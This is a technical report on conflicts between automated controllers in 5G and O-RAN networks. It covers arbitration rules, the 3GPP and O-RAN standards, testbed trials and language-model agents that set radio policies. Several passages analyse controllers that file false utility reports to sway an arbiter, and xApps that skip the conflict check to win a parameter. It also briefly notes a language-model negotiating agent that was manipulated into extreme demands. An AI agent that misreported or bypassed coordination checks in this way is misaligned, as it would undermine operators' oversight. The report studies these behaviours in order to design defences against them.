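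Banerjee, Mwanje and Carle examined misreporting by controllers in a 2022 study of trust in multi-vendor automation. According to Wadud and colleagues, false utility reports from one controller reduced overall performance by 10% in a simulation of five 5G cells. The harm in a real network would depend on how sharply the controllers' goals conflict. In the first Hamburg test, for example, the same power setting almost fully met both controllers' goals, so either one could have gained little by misreporting.

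### Detection and random noise

Banerjee proposes two defences. The first uses regression, which fits a curve to past data, to detect manipulative controllers so that the operator can shut them down. The second, called CoDeRa, is for cases where the network depends on the service a manipulative controller provides. It adds controlled random noise to the arbiter's decisions, which should make it harder for a controller to learn which report leads to which setting.

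The noise also gives slightly wrong settings to controllers that report accurately. In the example with p1, the plain product is highest at 40. A shift of 5 in either direction lowers the product by 3.4%, and a shift of 10 lowers it by 13%. Enough noise to hide the rule could therefore do as much harm as the manipulation.

Noise also doesn't remove the incentive to misreport for a vendor that already knows the rule. Suppose the arbiter picks the offset with the highest product in four decisions out of five and otherwise picks one of the three offsets at random. B's true utility then averages 0.49 with accurate reports and 0.73 with the false report. Wadud and colleagues say that CoDeRa cannot correct measurements a controller has falsified.

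Comparing each report with later measurements would not expose B's false figures, because they concern offsets that the arbiter did not apply. B's report of 0.8 for +4 dB was accurate, and the network's measurements confirm it after the arbiter applies +4 dB. To expose the false figures, the operator would have to try 0 dB or find records from a time when 0 dB was in force under similar traffic. Random noise might help, since it would occasionally lead the arbiter to try a setting that a false report had ruled out.

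### Payments, and a rule that does without them

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is economists' standard way to make accurate reports worthwhile. The arbiter chooses the value with the highest sum of reported utilities, and each participant pays for the loss it causes the others.

With accurate reports, the utilities in the offset example sum to 1.0 at −4 dB, 1.1 at 0 dB and 1.0 at +4 dB, so the arbiter chooses 0 dB. Without B, it would have chosen −4 dB, where A's utility is 0.9 instead of 0.6. B therefore pays the difference of 0.3 and keeps 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. With B's false report, the arbiter chooses +4 dB and A's utility falls to 0.2. B then pays 0.7 and keeps 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, so the false report makes B worse off.

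None of the studies that Wadud and colleagues surveyed uses VCG or any other mechanism that makes accurate reporting the best strategy. They give several reasons why it would be difficult:

- Controllers generally have no money to pay with. An operator could bill the vendors instead, but it would first have to agree with them on what 0.1 units of handover quality are worth.
- Utilities depend on KPIs that nobody can predict exactly. VCG can give a controller a reason to report its best estimate, but it cannot make that estimate correct.
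- Actions interact, and many parameters are continuous. The value of an offset depends on the hysteresis and the transmit power, so controllers would have to rate combinations of settings. Five parameters with only ten values each already have 100,000 combinations.

VCG maximizes the sum, so an operator that chose the product for its fairness would have to give that up. VCG can also fail when one vendor supplies several controllers. If two of them exaggerate how much they want the same value, and either report alone would secure it, then removing one report wouldn't change the outcome, so VCG charges neither controller.

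In simpler cases, an arbiter can do without payments. It asks each controller only for its best value, adds a default set by the operator, and applies the middle value. In the example, A reports −4, B reports +4 and the default is 0, so the arbiter applies 0 dB. No false report can help B. If B reported +10, the middle value would still be 0, and if it reported −6, the middle value would be −4, which is further from B's best value.

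This rule works only if each controller's utility falls steadily on both sides of one best value. The load balancer in Banerjee's simulation doesn't meet that condition, because its best power was either 20 or 70 dBm, with lower utility in between. The rule also ignores how much each controller stands to lose, which the Eisenberg–Gale weights were meant to reflect.

### Votes weighted by past accuracy

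TACIT (Armstrong, Fallon and Fallon, 2026) replaces payments with reputation. As Wadud and colleagues describe it, rApps evaluate one another's proposals without a central arbiter. Each rApp predicts how a proposal would affect its own KPIs and votes with a utility. TACIT combines the votes in a Nash product weighted by reputation, then updates each rApp's reputation based on the observed network outcomes.

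Giving a controller's utility a lower weight can cancel the effect of its false report. Suppose A's utility keeps an exponent of 1, while B's has been reduced to 0.25 because of its poor record. With B's false report, the weighted products for −4, 0 and +4 dB are 0.28, 0.34 and 0.19, so the choice returns to 0 dB.

But B would first have to acquire a poor record, and its successful false report does not produce one, because the network only tests B's prediction for +4 dB, which is accurate. Reputation works better against a broken controller that mispredicts the results of settings the network adopts. The experiment tested this case, using a simulation with 19 cells and seven rApps, and TACIT limited the influence of a failing rApp.

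Rewarding accuracy could also shift influence towards goals whose results are easy to predict. A cell's energy use probably varies less than its number of dropped calls. An energy-saving rApp could therefore build a better reputation than a handover optimiser that reports just as carefully, and win more of the votes between them.

Plain voting also has problems. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes an experiment outside telecoms in which three parties voted on changes to a rule they shared. Under majority voting, a change that harmed one party passed with the votes of the two it did not affect. When two parties proposed opposite corrections, each passed in turn and the rule kept switching. When changes needed unanimous approval, a mistaken party vetoed the correct change in 32 of 200 random trials with noisy data. Votes also revealed private information. One party made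 nine proposals and used another party's votes on them to estimate that party's secret limit at 37, when the true figure was 38. A controller that could observe its rivals' votes might use the same method to work out how much it needs to misreport.

A reputation is also of little use if it stays inside one vendor's system. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) proposes standard notifications that would pass changes in trust from one vendor's management system to another's. The delays assumed in its simulation total 15 to 95 milliseconds per notification, which would be fast enough for rApps.

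### An auditable ledger

Armstrong's ORACLE (2026) keeps a record that vendors and the operator can check afterwards. According to Wadud and colleagues, it stores each proposed setting and its predicted effect on KPIs in a permissioned ledger, a shared database that only approved parties may write to. Programs on the ledger apply a published decision rule and link each decision to the outcome that followed.

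ORACLE does not detect conflicts or check that a prediction is true, so B's false report would enter the ledger like any other. But if B had rated 0 dB poorly in a hundred negotiations, and the ledger showed that B's KPI did well whenever the network used 0 dB, an auditor would later have grounds to question B's vendor. The vendors could also verify that the operator had applied the agreed rule.

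The prototype ran on four computers that validated the entries. It processed 932 decisions from 257 simulated conflicts, with a mean delay of 15.4 seconds. The SOCRATES load balancer acted every second, so it would have missed about 15 turns while waiting for one decision. The handover optimiser in the same experiment acted once a minute, so it could have waited. ORACLE therefore suits slow rApps, while xApps would need a faster arbiter whose decisions an operator could audit afterwards.

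Publishing the rule also undermines CoDeRa's approach, which uses random noise meant to keep controllers from learning how the arbiter decides. An operator could publish the rule and still add noise, but a vendor could then calculate which false report would benefit it most on average.

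## What do the standards require, and what do they leave open?

The mobile industry's standards define who may settle a conflict and what information that party receives. They mostly leave the choice of winner to the operator, or to the supplier if the operator doesn't choose, so an operator that wants to publish its arbiter's decision rule generally has to write the rule itself.

### 3GPP's coordinator

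3GPP had described most of the basic tools by the time 4G networks were spreading. *Self-Organizing Networks (SON) Policy Network Resource Model (NRM) Integration Reference Point (IRP)* (2012) lists requirements for the systems that manage SON functions. It defines a conflict as several functions trying to change the same or associated parameters, with the result that at least one may miss its target. Associated parameters can belong to one cell, such as its power and antenna tilt, or to neighbouring cells. The definition therefore covers both direct and indirect conflicts, but 3GPP gives only examples of associated parameters. It also leaves detection to each use case. One sign it suggests is two functions making changes at the same time, or while an earlier change is still taking effect.

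The coordinator may be in either of two places. In the centralised arrangement, the operator's network management system identifies and resolves conflicts. In the distributed and hybrid arrangements, that system sends policies to a lower-level manager closer to the equipment. The lower-level manager resolves the conflicts it can and passes the rest back up.

The operator can use its policy to rank the functions, assign weights to their targets, set preferred ranges of values or bar further changes to a parameter "for a certain amount of time". It can also simply have the lower-level manager report conflicts. These options include early forms of priority arbitration and the dwell time, but 3GPP doesn't specify how long the dwell time should be or how to choose it.

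If the operator sets no policy, the lower-level manager must apply a default, and 3GPP does not specify which one. One supplier could rank load balancing first and another handover optimisation, and both would comply. In the *ACCoRD* simulations, the choice of which function to rank first determined whether a priority arbiter was better or worse than no arbiter.

### What the coordinator has to know

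3GPP distinguishes between what a system "shall" do, which is mandatory, and what it "should" do, which is a recommendation. For a coordinator in the operator's management system, the information falls into both groups:

| Information about SON functions | Status |
|---|---|
| Whether a function is active | Mandatory |
| Which function changed a parameter | Mandatory |
| How long the parameter should then stay unchanged | Recommended |
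| Which target justified the change | Recommended |

Suppose load balancing raises a cell's offset from 0 to 4 dB. The standards require that the coordinator be able to find out that load balancing made the change. If it also has a ranking, it can apply a fixed priority. But to decide how long to wait before allowing another change, or to weigh the load target against a handover target, it needs the information that the standards only recommend, which a compliant system may not provide.

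A coordinator in the lower-level manager must be able to alert the operator's system when it cannot resolve a conflict. But the standards only recommend that the alert include the names of the functions, parameters or targets involved, so a compliant alert could contain little more than the fact that a conflict exists.

The specification also lets the operator switch a function off, forbid it to act at certain times or, in some cases, require confirmation before it acts. The operator can also allow load balancing from one cell to another and prohibit it in the opposite direction, which would stop two balancers from sending the same users back and forth. To set this restriction, the operator must know in advance which cells are likely to cause trouble.

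3GPP's general procedure for a single SON function can cause problems when several are running. After making a change, a function monitors the network for a set period and may restore the earlier configuration if the result is unsatisfactory. Suppose a load balancer makes a useful change, and handover optimisation changes the hysteresis during the monitoring period. If performance then drops, the load balancer may undo its own change. If the saved configuration includes the hysteresis, restoring it would undo the optimiser's change too. 3GPP requires each function to have at least one performance indicator, which can be used to compare performance before and after the function acts, but it sets no such test for several functions together.

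The 2012 specification defines a role and the minimum content of some messages, but it does not include a decision rule or a test of the joint result.

### From SON functions to closed loops in 5G

3GPP's *TS 28.313* (2024), which covers the management of SON in 5G, keeps the division into centralised, distributed and hybrid arrangements. It also distinguishes centralised functions that work within one management domain from those that work across several.

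3GPP has also studied closed control loops (CCLs) more generally, in the draft report TR 28.867. By October 2024, the draft contained solutions for conflicts between loops, but its terminology was still unsettled. Nokia's *pCR 28.867 Revise terminology on CCL conflicts* (2024) pointed out that the draft used its names for conflicts inconsistently. It also raised the name "coordination CCL", which the draft used for the entity that handles conflicts, as an issue, though it agreed with the draft's assumption that this entity is itself a CCL. A second proposal, Nokia's *pCR 28.867 Clarify Solution for CCL conflicts* (2024), added procedure flows to solutions that the draft had described only in words.

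Both documents are proposals for a study, so they don't require anything of suppliers. But if the coordinator is another control loop, an operator has to include it when checking whether the whole system is stable.

### Asking before acting

O-RAN has a more concrete procedure. The O-RAN Software Community (O-RAN SC) develops open-source software for O-RAN networks. O-RAN SC's *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023) describes how an xApp can check a command before sending it to a base station:

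1. The xApp sends a request to a component called the conflict manager. The request identifies the target, such as a phone, and lists the parameters that the xApp intends to change.
2. The conflict manager checks its record of recent commands and requests for the same target and parameters.
3. It replies that the command may or will not cause a conflict. It can add a list of the conflicting parameters and a short explanation.
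4. If there is no conflict, the xApp sends the command. Otherwise, it discards the command and continues.

The conflict manager deletes each entry in its record when a configurable timer expires. In effect, the procedure decides conflicts by letting the first xApp to claim a parameter keep it until the timer runs out, regardless of which command would be better for the network. Requests also update the record, so an xApp could reserve a parameter by asking about it, without ever changing it.

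The reply gives its answer in a field called "isRequestConflicting", but O-RAN SC defines "true" to mean that the command will *not* cause a conflict. The workflow uses the same reversed meaning. A developer who relied on the name would program an xApp to send the commands that clash and discard the harmless ones.

The 2023 design covers only direct conflicts. O-RAN SC planned to add indirect conflicts later, once the conflict manager could find correlations between parameters. Until then, a change to the hysteresis would not count as a conflict with a change to the offset. The request format is also limited to phones as targets, with cells and slices marked as future additions.

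### What happens if an xApp does not ask

An xApp can send a command without asking first. The platform then forwards the command to the base station and gives the conflict manager a copy. The conflict manager records the command and starts the timer, just as if the xApp had asked.

Suppose the timer is 10 seconds, and xApp A moves a phone to a neighbouring cell without querying the conflict manager. Three seconds later, xApp B is about to move the phone back. If B queries the conflict manager first, the manager reports a possible conflict and B discards its command, so the phone stays in the new cell. If B doesn't query it either, B's command takes effect and the phone returns to its original cell.

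An xApp that asks before sending a command is therefore at a disadvantage against one that does not. It may have to discard its own command, while its claim to a parameter restrains only other xApps that ask. A vendor that wants its product to score well on its own KPI has a reason to leave the request out. The workflow also relies on the xApp to follow the answer and discard the command itself. O-RAN SC describes no mechanism at the base station's interface that would block the command if the xApp sent it anyway.

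Asking can still benefit an xApp that uses the answer to learn that another controller is active. The xApp would then be less likely to attribute the other controller's effects to its own last step, a mistake that the handover optimiser in SOCRATES probably made. But this benefit depends on how the vendor designs the xApp, and it may not make up for the commands the xApp loses.

An operator could avoid the problem by making the check compulsory, as in Adamczyk and Kliks's framework and the "conflict avoidance mode" that Adamczyk later proposed. No xApp could then gain an advantage by skipping the check, but every command would have to wait for it.

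### The O-RAN Alliance's reports

The O-RAN Alliance's Working Group 3, which is responsible for the near-real-time RIC and the E2 interface, published its first report on conflict mitigation in October 2024. According to the Alliance's *74 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2024* (2024), the report covers only E2-related conflicts between xApps. It describes the problems, offers solutions with brief evaluations and makes recommendations for later standards. Because it is a technical report, suppliers are not obliged to adopt any role, message or rule it may recommend.

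Wadud and colleagues classify this group's work on detection and mitigation as "procedural", whereas they credit other studies with methods for doing both. Santos notes in *O-RAN Forensics* that the Alliance recognises the need for a conflict-mitigation service but has no standardised method for detecting or mitigating conflicts.

Working Group 2, which is responsible for the non-real-time RIC, took up the subject later. Its first study of conflicts between A1 policies appeared in the O-RAN Alliance's *60 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2025* (2025). Such a conflict could arise if one policy required the near-real-time RIC to save energy in an area while another guaranteed throughput to a slice there. Operators can already express both goals in the Alliance's standard formats. The study recommends ways to detect and avoid such conflicts.

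The O-RAN Alliance's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) lists a second version of that study and a new report on conflicts involving R1, the interface between rApps and their platform. The new report covers detection, arbitration and mitigation, and again offers possible solutions and recommendations. The Alliance has moved from conflicts between xApps to conflicts between policies and then to conflicts involving rApps, but all three documents are studies or technical reports.

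The Alliance has also studied management by intent, in which the operator states a goal and the software works out the commands. The 2024 version, which is also a report rather than a binding specification, expanded on "intent negotiation".

ETSI publishes many O-RAN documents under its own numbers, but they are not an independent set of rules. For the architecture description, ETSI adopted the O-RAN Alliance's text "as is" after an ETSI technical committee approved it, and it gives no warranty that the content is accurate or complete.

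### Between RICs and between tiers

The guidance procedure can catch only conflicts with commands that the conflict manager has on record. Suppose two near-real-time RICs control neighbouring cells and each has its own conflict manager. An xApp on the first RIC requests guidance on handing a phone over to the second RIC's cell, and the first conflict manager reports no conflict. An xApp on the second RIC then requests guidance on sending the phone back. The second conflict manager has no record of the first command, so it also reports no conflict. The phone can therefore bounce between the cells even though both xApps have followed the procedure.

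3GPP's older specification addresses conflicts between tiers, whereas Working Group 3's first report covers only conflicts between xApps. The specification requires the operator to be able to set a policy for coordinating SON functions with configuration changes from the management system above them. It also provides for a lower-level coordinator to pass an unresolved conflict upwards. The comparable case in O-RAN is a conflict between an xApp's command over E2 and an rApp's change over O1, which the report doesn't cover. Wadud and colleagues list conflict management across tiers, and checks on whether a resolution worked, among the significant gaps in the field.

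In the second version of its policy study, Working Group 2 has begun to examine whether the handling of A1 policy conflicts is compatible with the handling of conflicts related to R1 services. Compatibility matters because conflict-mitigation mechanisms can themselves conflict, and Adamczyk warns that they must not interfere with each other.

For example, an arbiter in the near-real-time RIC might reject a load balancer's request and block it from changing a cell's offset for 10 seconds. An arbiter in the non-real-time RIC might then settle a dispute between two rApps by sending down a policy to move users out of that cell. The load balancer would have to carry out the policy but is still blocked, so the users stay in the cell until the block ends, even though the near-real-time RIC may report that the policy is in force.

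### Should a standard name the winner?

Together, these documents divide the work roughly as follows:

| Question | Standard or published design | Operator | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles a conflict? | Defines a coordinator or conflict manager | Chooses where it sits, if the products allow it | Builds it |
| What must a controller report? | A minimum, such as which function changed a parameter | Can ask for more in a contract | Decides whether to provide the recommended items |
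| How long does a change block others? | Provides for a waiting period or timer | Sets the length | May suggest a length |
| Which goal wins? | Usually left open | Sets ranks or weights | Chooses the default if the operator sets none |
| Must an xApp ask first? | Optional in the O-RAN SC design | Can insist on it when buying | Decides whether its xApp asks |

Standards bodies have good reasons not to specify which controller wins a conflict. 3GPP recognises that even one controller can have conflicting goals, since reducing needless handovers can cause more failed ones. It wants operators to be able to choose the balance. A railway operator running a private network might reasonably choose differently from the operator of a city's public network. Even within one network, the best order of priority can change with conditions.

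A rule in a standard would also be slow to correct, whereas an operator that found its own ranking was causing dropped calls could change it the same day. The O-RAN Alliance's *Inside O-RAN specification development* (2026) describes technical standards as the product of debate and compromise among many companies. The Alliance publishes documents three times a year. Each batch needs approval from the group that wrote it and from a steering committee, followed by a 60-day review of intellectual property rights and a final decision by the board. The batch completed in July 2026 was due in October, and the O-RAN Alliance's *News & Events* (2026) announced it on October 11.

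This restraint mainly hurts the companies that write controllers. If each operator uses a different arbiter, an xApp's vendor does not know whether a clashing request will be rejected, delayed or replaced by another value. An xApp that learned its policy under one arbiter may do poorly under another, so the vendor has to test against many arbiters or accept that risk. Adamczyk argues for standardisation for similar reasons. He wants the industry to handle conflicts uniformly and different vendors' components to work together.

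The standard leaves the operator to choose which goal prevails, but companies that sell the software can also influence the outcome. The supplier's default applies if the operator sets no policy. And where xApps can act without first making a request, those that skip the request have an advantage.

There is a strong case for standards to leave the ranking of goals open, but it does not justify leaving the procedure so loose. A standard could require every command to pass the check, define what a refusal means, and require the report to include the waiting time and the reason for a change. None of this would force an operator to prefer energy saving to throughput. The main drawbacks would be extra delay and more work for suppliers, and the fastest control loops might need an exemption.

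A standard could also specify a test for conflict mitigation without prescribing which controller should prevail. Adamczyk proposes that mitigation must not leave the network worse off than having none, and should improve performance in most cases. A laboratory could run the same set of controllers with and without mitigation and compare the KPIs that the operator has chosen. The test would still need a way to weigh a gain on one KPI against a loss on another, but the operator could set those weights beforehand.

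In 2023, Adamczyk found no established standards for testing conflict mitigation and no agreed measures for comparing methods. The first version of the Alliance's R1 test specification, published in October 2024, contained one procedure, which checked whether a service could register with the platform. An rApp could pass it and still undo the work of other rApps. The Alliance has much more experience with conformance tests for hardware interfaces. Its test specification for the link between the distributed unit and the radio unit had reached version 16 by July 2026.

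## How much of this has been tested on real networks?

Most evidence on controller conflicts comes from simulations, and operators have published little about conflicts in their own networks. In a trial published in 2025, researchers in Virginia ran the same two xApps with and without an arbiter, using real phones and a real radio link. Few teams have made this kind of comparison, which a conformance test for conflict mitigation would need.

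### What the 106 papers tested

Wadud and colleagues sort the papers in their survey by method:

| Architecture | Papers | Simulation | Testbed or emulator | Offline data | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SON | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cognitive functions | 15 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| O-RAN | 71 | 41 | 19 | 5 | 6 |

The SON figure is the 106 minus the other two groups and one edge computing simulation that belongs to none of the three. Altogether, 71 papers used simulation and 21 used a testbed or an emulator. SON work on networks with equipment from several manufacturers also relied on simulation. *Coordination of SON Functions in Multi-vendor Small Cell Networks* (2017) reports that coordinating three functions reduced cell ID conflicts by over 15% in a simulator.

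The testbed category is broad. Five of its 19 O-RAN papers are on the survey's list of background studies, which Wadud and colleagues leave out of their counts of detection and mitigation. One of the five ran a single xApp. Another, by Hoffmann and colleagues, used two RIC platforms but could not test conflicts systematically because the platforms had no component for mitigating them. The category also includes the ORACLE ledger, although its conflicts came from a simulator. The tests of PACIFISTA and AURA used real network software, but neither sent radio signals through the air.

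Of the 38 papers in the survey's table on arbitration, Wadud and colleagues rate the evidence of seven as strong, and all seven are simulations. They rate the five testbed papers, whose tests are more realistic, as moderate or weak. For the later steps, the survey lists only four papers on enforcing a decision and five on checking its effect on the network. None of those last five is a testbed study, which helps explain why nobody has shown the whole cycle for an implicit conflict on physical equipment.

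### Two xApps, three phones and a real radio link

Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues describe the Virginia trial in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025). They believe it was the first to test conflict mitigation over the air. The trial used one indoor cell, three Samsung phones and O-RAN SC's open-source RIC, in a test centre recognised by the O-RAN Alliance. The cell had two slices, A for priority users and B for everyone else.

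Two rule-based xApps set the slices' PRB quotas every 10 seconds. One always split the PRBs evenly. The other used this formula:

A's quota = ½ × (A's share of the phones + 1 ÷ number of slices)

With one phone in each slice, the formula gave 50%, so the xApps agreed. After a minute, a third phone joined slice A. The formula then gave ½ × (2/3 + 1/2), or about 58%, while the other xApp still requested 50%. In the runs without an arbiter, the two xApps overwrote each other from then on. When the arbiter was active, it always rejected the even split.

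The team made ten runs of each kind and analysed the data from one minute after the third phone connected. Variability here is the standard deviation of each phone's throughput over time, averaged across the phones.

| | Without arbiter | With arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Average throughput per phone (Mbit/s) | 14.2 | 15.1 |
| Lowest and highest run average | 12.0 and 17.4 | 10.7 and 17.6 |
| Average variability (Mbit/s) | 2.96 | 0.65 |
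| Lowest and highest variability in a run | 2.18 and 4.88 | 0.11 and 1.51 |

The arbiter reduced variability by 78%, and every run with it was steadier than any run without it. The 0.9 Mbit/s difference in average throughput is less certain because it is small compared with the spread between runs.

The disagreement over quotas is too small to explain all of the swing in throughput. In the least steady run, the throughput of the phone in slice B varied between about 10 and 24 Mbit/s, a factor of 2.4, while its slice's quota should have varied only between 42% and 50%, a factor of 1.2. Sultana and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to the contradictory commands, but something must have amplified their effect, perhaps the way the base station applied each new quota. A simulator that left out this amplification would have underestimated the harm.

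The trial shows that software can intercept xApp commands on physical equipment and stop a direct conflict, but not that an arbiter is better than removing one of the xApps. Rejecting every clashing command from the second xApp should have much the same result as switching it off, and the team did not test the first xApp alone. Sultana and colleagues also do not report how long the check delayed each command.

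More tests over real radio links followed in 2026, all still small. xTRUCE, which calculates settings within hard limits, ran on one cell with four devices. Wadud and colleagues describe an experiment by Sinha and colleagues on slicing and scheduling with five commercial phones.

### Records from 800 live cells

A 2024 study by Armstrong, Fallon and Fallon used an operator's historical records from a much larger network, covering about 800 4G cells, to predict how a proposed configuration change would affect KPIs. A 2025 system called CAMINO added data on weather, traffic and local events.

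According to Wadud and colleagues, CAMINO groups cells with similar configurations, predicts the effect of a proposed change, and accepts or rejects the change based on outside conditions and the operator's goals. If an rApp proposed tilting an antenna further down, for example, CAMINO could use the records of similar cells to estimate the effect on throughput, and reject the change if a stadium event that evening made it too risky.

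Few other studies have real measurements like these. But CAMINO never acted on the live network, and the survey found no accuracy figure, comparison with another detector or test of statistical significance, so it is unclear how often its predictions were right. Past records can also be misleading if engineers chose the settings in response to traffic, as in the earlier carrier example. Grouping similar cells reduces this problem only if the groups account for whatever guided those choices.

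The number 800 also refers to cells, not controllers. The studies are evidence that software can screen changes across a large area, but they do not show how many controllers can safely share it.

### Rules, learned policies and larger groups

The physical tests provide the most evidence about simple, rule-based controllers. Sultana and colleagues' xApps each followed a formula, and AURA's controllers followed fixed rules. PACIFISTA profiled three learned xApps but reported no results from running them together.

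Other teams have put learned controllers on testbeds without fully testing how to resolve conflicts between them. According to the survey, Kouchaki and colleagues coordinated several learned xApps on a software testbed but did not try to demonstrate conflict detection or resolution. Salmi and colleagues tested arbitration between two xApps as a game with budgets and penalties, but did not measure whether the network's KPIs recovered. In MAESTRO, by Chatzistefanidis and colleagues, language-model agents negotiate on behalf of businesses that share a network. Its experiments showed that a vulnerable agent could be pushed into extreme demands for throughput, but the conflict was between the businesses' goals, not between commands from competing xApps.

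The evidence that learned controllers harm each other's performance therefore comes mainly from simulations such as Mwanje's. His pair of learned controllers did worse than the rule-based pair in SOCRATES, but the two projects used different simulators, users and measures, so the comparison does not show that learning makes conflicts worse. Wadud and colleagues also find no basis for ranking either learned or static coordination above the other.

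There is even less evidence on larger groups. PACIFISTA profiled eight xApps but ran no more than two at once. The survey describes a system called CoDR that handled five rApps at the same time on O-RAN SC software, but the radio network was simulated. Simulations have included more controllers, with 21 in Tall and colleagues' work and up to 50 xApps in GenC's synthetic data.

A successful test of two controllers is weak evidence that a larger group will work. Identical controllers with a gain of 0.6 and fresh data settle in groups of two or three but not four, according to the earlier calculation, so testing every group of three would not reveal the problem.

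### No common benchmark

The results are hard to combine because researchers have no shared benchmark for any of the three types of conflict, or for recovery after an intervention. Load balancing with handover optimisation is the most studied pair, yet each team used different measures. Lobinger and colleagues counted unsatisfied users and link failures, Adamczyk and Kliks added blocked calls and a satisfaction score, and *ACCoRD* used a weighted penalty that leaves out satisfaction. The 3% improvement in one study can't be compared directly with the 78% in another.

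Some of the older results would be difficult to repeat because several SON papers omit the random seeds that determine where simulated users appear, and Iacoboaiea and colleagues used a proprietary simulator. Adamczyk adds that researchers lack access to realistic testbeds.

Wadud and colleagues propose a benchmark that would start with familiar pairs of xApps, go on to groups with known causes of conflict, and include larger networks with real traffic. The benchmark could use public data from Colosseum, but researchers have not agreed on how to provoke conflicts or score the results. It would also have to label conflicts correctly, which is easy when the experimenters cause them but much harder with an operator's records, where a change in traffic can look like a conflict.

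### What suppliers and operators have disclosed

Suppliers say more about live networks than operators do. In *Rakuten Symphony RIC Delivers Real-World RAN Intelligence for MNOs*, an article that also advertises his company's product, Prasad (2025) writes that the company runs several rApps in production at scale. In his example, one rApp tilts antennas to help users at the edge of a cell while another lowers transmit power to limit interference. Rakuten Symphony's software resolves such clashes using the operator's goals and the rApps' priorities, and it limits the rate of changes when it shuts down cells to save energy. Prasad mentions "snags and tough scenarios" in live networks but describes none of them and gives no figures.

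Ericsson's *Why managing conflict between rApps is vital for RAN automation at scale* goes into more detail about the controls an operator would want:

- a log of what each rApp changed, when and where
- limits on which parts of the network an rApp may modify
- a warning at installation if two rApps declare the same parameters or KPIs
- a period after each change when only a higher-priority rApp may change the parameter again
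- a ban on changes during maintenance windows

According to the article, Ericsson's platform "will support" these approaches, so the list describes a plan. The article's example of two rApps tilting one antenna up and down is hypothetical.

Operators have long wanted similar protection. SEMAFOUR, an EU project on managing SON functions, reported that operators need to see clearly what these functions change and are interested in being able to undo harmful changes. In its *Informative List of SON Use Cases*, NGMN, an alliance of operators, asks suppliers to provide a fallback procedure with every software upgrade and to keep the number of parameters to a minimum. Neither source shows how often operators have had to reverse a controller's decisions.

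An rApp or an arbiter can respond to another program's change only if it learns of that change. Deutsche Telekom tested rApps from several companies in its laboratory and described the work in a 2023 white paper published by the O-RAN Alliance. According to Mobile Europe, the operator found that suppliers' basic notifications of configuration changes were still immature and that rApps could not yet simply be plugged in.

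The white paper on conflicts from i14y Lab (2024), a German test laboratory, also proposes a process but does not implement it. According to Wadud and colleagues' summary, the process includes checks before installation, before each action and afterwards, and ranks simultaneous conflicts by severity, reach and the new vulnerabilities they create.

Two years later, a group of suppliers and operators demonstrated such checks at an industry event in Copenhagen. TM Forum's *Autonomy breaks without coordination* explains that each controller registers which parameters it may change and where. The system compares every proposed action with the operator's existing service commitments, then approves it, rejects it with a reason or requests a different proposal. An approval can include a time limit and conditions for reversing the change.

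Graeme White of Telstra, an Australian operator that backed the project, said that without conflict management, "operators cannot safely turn these capabilities on". Red Hat, a software company that took part, writes that people usually have to intervene when automated functions conflict, and that most operators still leave many complex tasks to staff. These statements are hard to reconcile with Prasad's description of the problem as solved, unless Rakuten Symphony is well ahead of its competitors. Both sides have a product or project to promote, and neither has published measurements that would resolve the disagreement.

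### Why clashes in service are hard to find

None of these disclosures describes a specific clash in a live network and says which controllers were involved, how long it lasted and how many users it affected. *Handover Configurations in Operational 5G Networks* (2025), a study of live networks, comes closest. It cites earlier research on instability in 3G and 4G where cells' mobility rules are managed separately. Badly matched rules can make phones bounce between cells even if no controller ever changes them, so this is not evidence that controllers undo each other's work.

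One reason for the lack of reports may be that open markets for controllers are so new. AT&T (2025) announced in July 2025 that it was the first operator to use a third-party rApp to optimise a live network. If that is right, rApps from rival suppliers have had little time to conflict on live networks. More may conflict soon, since Converge Digest reports that over 100 rApps are available for Ericsson's platform and that operators including AT&T, Swisscom, Telstra and Vodafone are deploying automation based on it. But the newness of these markets cannot explain the lack of reports about SON functions, which have been in commercial use for much longer.

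Operators may also have prevented most clashes by keeping controllers apart or requiring staff to approve changes. If so, the lack of incidents would be weak evidence of what happens once they remove those limits. Or clashes may occur without anyone recognising them.

Even specialists can overlook how closely two applications are linked. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a US government laboratory, reports in *2024 RIC Forum*, its account of its own event, that the organisers invited energy-saving and traffic-steering applications without fully appreciating the connection. Several of the demonstrations turned out to save energy by steering traffic.

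Commercial secrecy is another possible reason, since an operator gains little by announcing that its own software caused dropped calls. The logs that Ericsson describes would make clashes easier to count. In Ericsson's example, an entry would show that the platform stopped a coverage rApp from changing a cell at 10:03 because a capacity rApp had changed it at 09:54. An operator with such logs could publish how many changes per thousand were blocked in this way without naming a supplier or a location.

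## Which of these lessons hold for AI agents with broader authority?

The telecom lessons apply most directly to AI agents that change a known list of settings for one owner and see the results quickly. Language-model agents inside mobile networks still work under those conditions, but agents that write code, spend money or represent different people often do not.

### Language models inside the network

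*ORION* (Machado, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that turns an operator's plain-language request into radio settings. A language model in the slow management layer fills in a standard form for booking a network slice and names the type of slice. Ordinary code then checks the form, writes an A1 policy and calculates the slice's share of PRBs as the requested throughput divided by the cell's capacity, rounded up to a whole percentage. For example, a request for 150 Mbit/s in a cell with a capacity of 400 Mbit/s gets 38%.

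With GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, the system produced a policy for all 100 test requests. With three other models, it produced between 3 and 17, because the models skipped the booking tool or broke the form's rules. GPT-5 also named the wrong type of slice for 4% of requests, an error that checking the form cannot catch.

ORION uses a crude first-come, first-served rule for competing requests. Its simulated base station rejects any quota that would take the total above the cell's capacity, so if two slices each need 60% of a cell, the first request succeeds and the second fails, even if the second matters more. The prototype also does not adjust its policies in response to later measurements, so the tests could not have revealed an oscillation.

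The language model accounted for most of ORION's delay. In *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed each step on a working A1 and E2 path with a software base station. Interpreting a request took a median of 0.286 to 2.35 seconds, depending on the model. Sending the policy over A1 took 15.5 to 19.1 milliseconds, and the E2 command took 2.4 to 3.1 milliseconds. Two commercially hosted language models finished within the near-real-time RIC's one-second limit on 17.9% and 0% of calls. A "decision model", which picks each field of the policy from a fixed list instead of writing text, met the limit on 99.8% of calls.

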